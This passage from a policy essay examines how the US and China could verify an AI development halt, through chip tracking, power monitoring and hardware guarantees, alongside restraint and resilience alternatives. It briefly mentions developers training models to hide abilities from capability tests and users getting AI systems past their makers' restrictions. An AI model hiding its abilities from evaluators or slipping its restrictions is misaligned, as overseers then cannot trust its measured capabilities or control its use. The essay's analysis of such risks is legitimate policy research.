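New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, count it there and use cameras to make sure nobody removes it. Scher and Thiergart think much of this could be ready within a year if governments allowed access. If it worked, inspectors would mainly have to search for chips made before the halt.

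Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public records and satellite images to identify data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, including small companies it knows about and some owners it can't identify. If 1% of those 3.4 million chips went into a secret project and performed like H100s, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under three months. Governments with the power to demand sales records should be able to account for many more chips than a research group can, but they would have to account for nearly all of them.

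Satellites can reliably detect data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cheat could stay below that by dividing its chips among many buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Training one model across all of them would be less efficient, but even if it took 30% longer, a 29-day run would last only 38 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than rely on finding secret buildings.

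Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that a government hiding 100,000 chips on the seabed could power and cool them but would struggle to repair them. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Building the site would also require large pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, which other countries could watch. Teague and colleagues think a government breaking the treaty would be more likely to build underground or inside something that looked like an ordinary factory.

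### Checking what known chips are doing

Even when inspectors know where every chip is, they have to find out what it is computing. Training a new model and running an old one both consist of the same basic arithmetic. The main methods differ in how soon they could be ready:

| Method | What it can show | Scher and Thiergart's estimate of time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Declared chips are still there | Under 1 year | Undeclared chips |
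| Satellite images | New buildings and power lines | Under 1 year | Small or disguised sites |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups can't easily train a large model together | Under 1 year | Training that needs little communication |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | Activity looks like approved work | Under 2 years | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Re-running samples of declared work | The owner reported that work truthfully | 1–5 years | Work the owner didn't report |
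| Secure processors beside the chips | What the chips are computing | 2–5 years | Chips without the processor, or with a compromised one |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any kind of cheating | Under 1 year | Small, loyal teams |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is the most promising way to verify a halt that has to start soon. Inspectors might divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code. However, companies might have to give up some image and video services, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat the limits.

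Measuring power use is easier to fool. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips use 40% of their capacity when training and 20% when answering users. A cheat could disguise training as ordinary use by running it at half speed, which would take twice as long but might be well worth it. Inspectors could make this harder by briefly examining the code for approved work, recording how much power that work uses, and investigating any later change.

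Re-running declared work would give stronger evidence, but both governments would need a data centre they trusted not to leak that work. The governments would then compare the time each chip had been available with the work its owner could prove it had done. The total chip time left unexplained would have to be too little for a banned training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, are closest to ready. A determined government could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers improve them.

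Several weak layers of verification can add up to strong verification if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each catch 40% of cheating would together catch 78%. But whistleblowing and interviews could both fail because the staff are loyal or frightened. If two of the three layers always failed together, the total would drop to 64%.

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each has a 0.2% chance of doing so in a year, a project known to 500 people has a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one known to 50 people has a 10% chance. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and interviewing researchers in neutral countries. These measures might still reveal more about American projects than about Chinese ones, because China's government has more control over the press and its citizens'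 travel. Intelligence agencies could partly make up for this, but a government might have to expose a spy to prove what it knew.

All of these methods would also have to withstand cyberattacks that use AI. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cyber operation that now needs 1,000 skilled people might later involve 100,000 AI systems that match or exceed human experts. The two governments would therefore have an easier task if they built the inspection system before they needed it.

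### Guarantees built into the hardware

Hardware-enabled guarantees are devices that can prove what a chip has done or block forbidden uses of it. One design puts a small secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could report that a company had stayed within the computing limit without revealing the company's model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such devices for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install.

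Both governments would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also test one device in every thousand. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one of them. Inspectors could still miss the tampering when they tested it, and neither precaution helps with chips that a government claims to have lost. Expiring licences, which MIRI's researchers also suggest, could disable those chips.

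Aarne and Petrie support this technology, but they warn that the "basic destabilizing dynamic could remain" even under an agreement that solved every other problem. Both countries might prove that they were developing AI safely while one was still pulling far ahead. A limit on computing alone would not necessarily stop this, because the country with more chips could run more AI researchers and find better training methods sooner. The country falling behind would have the same reason to attack as before, even if the devices correctly showed that everyone had obeyed the rules.

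Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of promise that could address this fear. One would keep either country from getting far ahead. The other would let the leader advance but forbid it to develop anything that could disable its rival's nuclear forces. The leader would much prefer the second, but verifying it might eventually mean monitoring all of the leader's research. By the time the weaker country discovered an unforeseen threat, it might also have lost the economic and military strength to demand a better deal. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it makes the second promise much less reassuring. A halt is a promise of the first kind, provided it covers research on better methods as well as large training runs.

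Devices that report cheating may also keep the peace better than devices that block it. If a chip reports a violation, the other country can resume its own training at once. If everyone's chips block prohibited training and one country secretly learns to bypass the block, its rival can't resume training until it learns to do the same.

Aarne and Petrie's simple model shows how much this delay could matter. In it, even a 10% risk of catastrophe could keep two rivals in an agreement if winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as preserving the current balance and cheating first gives a 75% chance of winning. A rough calculation gives nearly the same threshold. If the current balance is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before any risk of catastrophe, so it becomes the worse choice once that risk exceeds about 11%. If early detection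 cuts the cheater's chance of winning to 60%, cheating is worth only 0.9, and keeping the agreement is better even with no risk of catastrophe. Good verification can therefore sustain an agreement when the two governments disagree about how dangerous a race would be.

### What inspectors might give away

The conflict between inspection and secrecy is especially severe for AI. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI falls into an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often identical.

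Inspectors could start before new verification technology is ready if they could read all the code running in a data centre. But Scher and Thiergart warn that governments might by then consider that code, and the models it runs, as secret as the locations of their nuclear weapons. A halt that began next year would therefore require much more openness from governments than one that began after five years of preparation.

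Inspectors could live at the data centre and have little contact with their own government. Scher and Thiergart add that during rapid progress, anything the inspectors learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years. But under a halt, old secrets would keep their value. An inspector who remembered an American training method could help China years later if the agreement collapsed and both countries started racing again.

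A register of chips would also be a list of targets, and Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres have shown that governments will attack such sites in wartime. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would protect other secrets but make the AI easier to attack. Each country might accept this risk if its rival's data centres were equally exposed, but probably not if it thought the rival was collecting addresses for a first strike.

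### Missiles and germs

Arms control offers both encouraging and alarming precedents. One encouraging precedent is the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors outside a plant in Utah.

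The INF Treaty still allowed the Votkinsk factory to make a longer-range missile, part of which closely resembled part of a banned one. Inspectors could measure and X-ray large containers as they left, but they couldn't move freely around the factory. This gave the United States useful evidence while keeping most of the factory's work secret. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

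The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of the work in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's size only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's main organisation, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

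Inspectors can count AI chips as they leave the factory, much as they can count missiles, because only a few factories make them. AI research, like biology, is harder to inspect, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and someone can memorize a better training method and take it out of the country. A halt that relied on counting chips would therefore become less reliable as training methods improved, even if inspectors tracked every chip.

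The Soviet breach lasted for years without causing a war between the superpowers, partly because biological weapons did not threaten to make American nuclear forces useless. A secret AI project might be more dangerous if it could produce a decisive advantage.

### When only one side submits to inspection

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart imagined a future in which an American company, working with the government, builds AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to start an intelligence explosion and threatens war if they continue. To avoid a conflict that might become nuclear, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring falls on the United States. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic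 gains.

This arrangement addresses the fear that causes preventive war, because China could watch American progress instead of relying on a promise. It is also simpler than monitoring both countries equally, because most of the chips are in the United States.

But American leaders would be opening their most valuable projects to a rival that had just threatened to attack them. They would also have little assurance about what China was doing. If the 1.1 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China all performed like H100s and worked together, they could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three days. Many are probably weaker, and no company controls them all, but China would have little need for a secret data centre if nobody inspected its known ones.

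Monitoring only the United States could remove China's reason to attack but give the United States one, because after halting its own development it would have good reason to worry that China was continuing unseen. The United States could reasonably accept heavier monitoring than China because it has more chips, but it would also need inspectors in China's large data centres.

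## Restraint and resilience: keeping the peace without a halt

Neither government has offered to stop developing AI or to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Some researchers think the two could still lower the risk of war while AI keeps improving. The country in the lead might convince its rival that it won't abuse its advantage, both countries might make themselves harder to attack, or they might keep their AI systems about equally capable.

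### A promise not to trample

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine the first possibility from the American side. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival, an act they call "trampling", even if AI made that easy. The strategy does not limit how far American AI advances. They think it deserves to be weighed against other ways of avoiding war, but do not claim it is the best.

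Patell and Guest defend this promise to Americans who would call it a concession to China. They argue that its purpose is American security, since a war with a near-equal would do the United States extreme harm even if it won. The promise would also have to cover private companies, because Chinese military researchers have treated a company's achievement as evidence of American state power. They did so when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, outplayed the best human Go players.

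Any government on its way to dominance would claim to be harmless, so words alone prove little. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, actions that would make little sense for a state that planned to break its word. Patell and Guest take four kinds from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would damage the reputation of a leader who broke it |
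| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | At once, but its later conduct can earn some of it back | Bomb shelters, which cost money now and reduce losses in a war |

Most of these examples show a willingness to fight. Showing restraint is harder, and sunk costs and instalments don't help. Suppose a preventive war would lose the United States 3, on the scale where the whole prize is worth 10, and dominance would be worth a further 4 to an aggressive American government. A government with no wish to dominate would give up as much as 3 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 7, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. China therefore can't treat Washington's sacrifice as evidence of restraint.

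Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they depend on what the state does later. If a government would lose more by breaking a promise than the 4 it would gain from dominance, even an aggressive government would keep the promise, and China wouldn't need to know which kind it faced. But damage to the government's reputation alone is unlikely to be a large enough loss. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them.

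### Power grows and leaders change

Patell and Guest name two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem. The more powerful AI becomes, the more a state gains by breaking its promise and the less the penalty deters it. A deposit equal to 5% of today's American economy would be only 0.5% of an economy that AI had made ten times larger.

The second obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. The United States agreed to a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president, although no change in Iran's strength explains the withdrawal.

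In Patell and Guest's model, the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide beforehand whether to attack. The rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is no higher than c/V, where c is what the rival would lose in a preventive war and V is what it would lose to an aggressive United States. If c is 1 and V is 5, the limit is 20%. Suppose each presidential election has a 10% chance of bringing in an aggressive government. Two elections would put the risk at 19%, just inside the limit, and a third would raise it to 27%. Regular diplomacy can give the rival fresh evidence about American intentions, but not about who will win an election eight years away.

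A promise of restraint can prevent an attack much more easily if the rival doubts that AI will give a decisive advantage. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would trample it if given such an advantage, and will attack only if the overall chance of being trampled is above 20%. If China is sure that the United States will get the advantage, American reassurance has to bring the 60% down to 20% to prevent an attack. If China thinks the advantage is only 50% likely, bringing the 60% down to 40% is enough. If it thinks the chance of the advantage is one in three or less, it has no reason to attack even without reassurance.

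This is why Patell and Guest consider restraint difficult in the worst case but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. They add that the promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up within ten years needs to trust it only until then.

But the doubt may disappear faster than trust can grow. If an American company visibly began an intelligence explosion, Chinese leaders might go from thinking an advantage possible to thinking it nearly certain within months, and a promise that had satisfied them before could become worthless. Restraint is therefore most dependable when there is the least motive for preventive war.

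### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest propose several modest measures and expect them to work only in combination. A president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. AI companies could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. That would be a useful signal even though users can often get AI systems to do things their makers tried to prevent.

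Congress could demand more control over the use of force, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers in combat and end within a day. The law would also need to address covert operations, since presidents can already delay telling most members of the intelligence committees about them, perhaps indefinitely.

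The Pentagon can limit some details of its most secret weapons to a few leaders and staff of the congressional committees that oversee them. To reassure China, it could give up that option for AI weapons. But Patell and Guest warn that announcing new rules for such weapons might suggest that the United States was about to have some. China could take that as a reason to hurry.

These measures would make an attack slower and more embarrassing and give officials who opposed it more chances to object, but they would not stop a determined president with overwhelming power. If China already doubts that an attack is coming, they may still be enough to reassure it.

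### Removing the option

A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible, through measures that Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. American developers might remove dangerous abilities from their AI systems, such as the ability to design weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, or train the systems to refuse such work no matter who asks.

Researchers don't yet know how to do either reliably. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Developers might try to make each generation pass the refusal on to the next, but Patell and Guest point out that this would also make it harder to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

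China would have to check that the known systems had these limits and that the United States had no secret systems without them. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of American computing power, much as they would under a halt. The strongest form of restraint therefore lacks one of the main attractions of restraint, that it seems to need less inspection.

Patell and Guest also sketch three mechanisms that they consider speculative:

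- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.
- **Active shields.** The engineer Eric Drexler proposed weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself on entering another country's airspace.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike by the United States would trigger the locking or destruction of valuable American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres.

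Escrow is the easiest to imagine, because companies already run computers in other countries. An aggressive America might take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host country while also striking its main target. Escrow goes against current American policy, since Trump wants American companies to build their data centres at home. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf also showed that a host country may be unable to protect the chips from other attackers.

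Active shields would reassure China only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal. Each side would also have a reason to fool them. The United States could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and China could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that only has to detect its own location would be harder to fool than one that has to identify who started a war.

Automatic punishment has a precedent in the Iran nuclear deal. A complaint by any participant could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. Sanctions returned that way in September 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the countries imposing them, and a state with a decisive advantage would be the hardest to punish.

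Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of the three today and aren't sure it should. They also worry that once a country can make binding promises, its adversaries will press it for more. A government that agreed not to destroy its rivals might next face demands about its alliances or trade.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller are more concerned with surviving whatever happens than with proving good intentions. A country with second-strike capability can ride out a nuclear attack, so it need not fire at the first warning. Their AGI Rideout strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War rivalry. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

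Mueller and Frelinger want to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave American leaders as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. In an interview for RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller objects to treating AI as a contest in which the first country past some threshold inevitably dominates the world, because people who see it that way neglect stability during the race. Frelinger adds that governments are acting on expectations about the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding.

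Mazarr offers a broader programme that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States would gather much better intelligence on foreign AI, including signs of misuse and loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
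- It would protect its AI industry, infrastructure and society against attacks and accidents, and keep the ability to retaliate.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) goes further and proposes that the central goal of public policy on AI should be resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

Like Frelinger and Mueller, Mazarr doesn't want to slow AI down. His programme depends on AI progressing gradually and unevenly, as he expects, with many of its advantages taking years to become tangible. He accepts that a sudden threshold could change this, and that leaders might act rashly if they believed one was near. But he expects the evidence of gradual progress to be clear enough to calm them.

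If he is right that progress will be gradual, his programme would mainly help with accidents, terrorists and crises, which are worth preparing for, because Fearon's theory already gives little reason for preventive war in that case. It is less clear how the programme would help with a Chinese government that believed American AI was about to leave it helpless. By promising not to attack, that government would give up its last means of stopping the United States. The promise might not hold anyway, since the two countries in Root's basic model end up sabotaging each other.

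Resilience also reassures the country that has it more than it reassures a rival. If the United States could withstand any Chinese attack, it would have less reason to strike first out of fear, but China might worry that the United States could attack safely. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with missile defence and agreed in 1972 to limit it. AI defences would raise the same worry if they could stop the missiles that China relies on for retaliation.

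Two of Mazarr's aims would conflict if both countries adopted them. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry and also to learn as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each side would be hiding data centres while searching for the other's, and would suspect that any hidden site was part of a secret bid for superintelligence. Hardening known sites would avoid some of that suspicion. So would protecting hospitals, power grids, nuclear command systems and other things both countries want to keep working.

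### Keeping the powers level

A rival that doesn't trust promises might accept a rule that stops anyone from getting far ahead. Aarne and Petrie describe seven ways to preserve such a balance, which governments could combine. Governments could limit the computing power and data used for each model, the total computing power in each country's data centres, or the abilities that finished models show in tests. They could share access to the best models, give each other a veto over new ones, or do all frontier development in a joint project. They could also cap the size of their armed forces, on the theory that a country needs hardware such as drones to win a war with AI.

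Limits on training are the easiest to check, but the country with more chips would keep its advantage in research. Tests of what models can do would be a better measure of the balance between countries if developers couldn't train their models to hide abilities. Nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable against a developer who wants to cheat.

Sharing is more interesting because it lets AI keep improving. Special hardware might let China use an American model privately without being able to copy it, and might prevent the United States from withdrawing access later. The United States might charge for that access. But equal access wouldn't make the two countries equally powerful, because a country with four times as many chips could run four times as many copies of the same model and might use them to invent better weapons.

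A veto would let the weaker country demand a slowdown or a share of the technology before it fell too far behind. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a less destructive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, since each side could stop the other's computers without bombing them. A joint project would require more of both governments, although Aarne and Petrie think one might develop from earlier sharing or vetoes.

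All of these would be a heavy burden on the leader, so the follower would do best to demand a balance early, while it still had the strength to bargain. Even with a perfect balance, either country could still attack out of fear of the other if the new weapons favoured whoever struck first.

### Would a halt be more reassuring?

The proposals ask a rival to trust different things:

| | What the rival must believe | What it must verify | What happens if the reassurance fails |
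|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of restraint | The leader won't trample it, even under new leaders | The leader's laws and AI systems, and the absence of secret ones | It may be too weak to respond |
| Rideout or Resilient Equilibrium | It could survive an attack and retaliate | Mainly its own defences | It discovers during a crisis that they don't work |
| Balance of capability | Neither side will get far ahead | Chips, training or access to shared models | It falls behind, but may still have the means to catch up |
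| Mutual halt | The other side isn't secretly advancing | Chips, training and research | The race resumes, and the cheat has a head start |

Resilience needs the least cooperation, since a government can build and test its own defences. But it can't test them against weapons that nobody has invented, which are the ones a government afraid of superintelligence has in mind.

Supporters of a halt can reply that a state is safer when its rival has no advantage than when the rival promises not to use one. Ukraine is a good example. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, but giving them up left it with little means of enforcing the promise.

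Suppose China would lose 5 if American AI left it helpless, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an all-powerful America would break its promise, for an expected loss of 1. Under a halt, China might notice American cheating and resume its own work in time, so that cheating would leave it helpless only 25% of the time. China's expected loss would then be no more than 1 even if it thought the United States was 80% likely to cheat. A halt can therefore reassure a government that has very little trust in its rival. But if AI had become so cheap to train that cheating would leave China helpless 80% of the time, China could tolerate only a 25% chance of American cheating.

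But a halt also rests on promises. Each government promises not to train a secret model and not to quit the halt when it sees a chance to win. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a two-stage model to study when governments would keep such promises. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. The two states then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

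In this model, fear of a catastrophe that would also hurt the violator deters some violations, but a state that only wants to reach AGI first will cheat unless its rival can detect it. Domestic oversight matters because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that they have stopped. Restraint can fail even when both governments want it, if one doubts that the other will let outsiders see what its industry is doing. RAND recommends licences, audits and registers of computing power, and suggests helping a rival pay to oversee its own companies.

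As in RAND's earlier model of repeated choices, detection becomes less useful as AGI approaches. By then, only penalties or rewards that continue after AGI arrives may discourage cheating, and only if the country that gets there first can't escape them. Patell and Guest hope to solve nearly the same problem with escrow. A halt that begins well before AGI avoids much of this problem, but one that begins at the last moment would need the same kind of guarantee as a promise of restraint.

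Washington would give up far less through restraint than through a halt, because the United States could keep its lead and whatever medicines, wealth and defences AI brings. Modest promises could also come before a halt. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggests that the 2024 pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons could lead to talks about limits on developing and using advanced AI. If those talks produced a halt, researchers could use the time to work on AI that reliably refuses to help with conquest and on ways for a rival to check that it does. The two governments would need something like this if they ever wanted to resume development.
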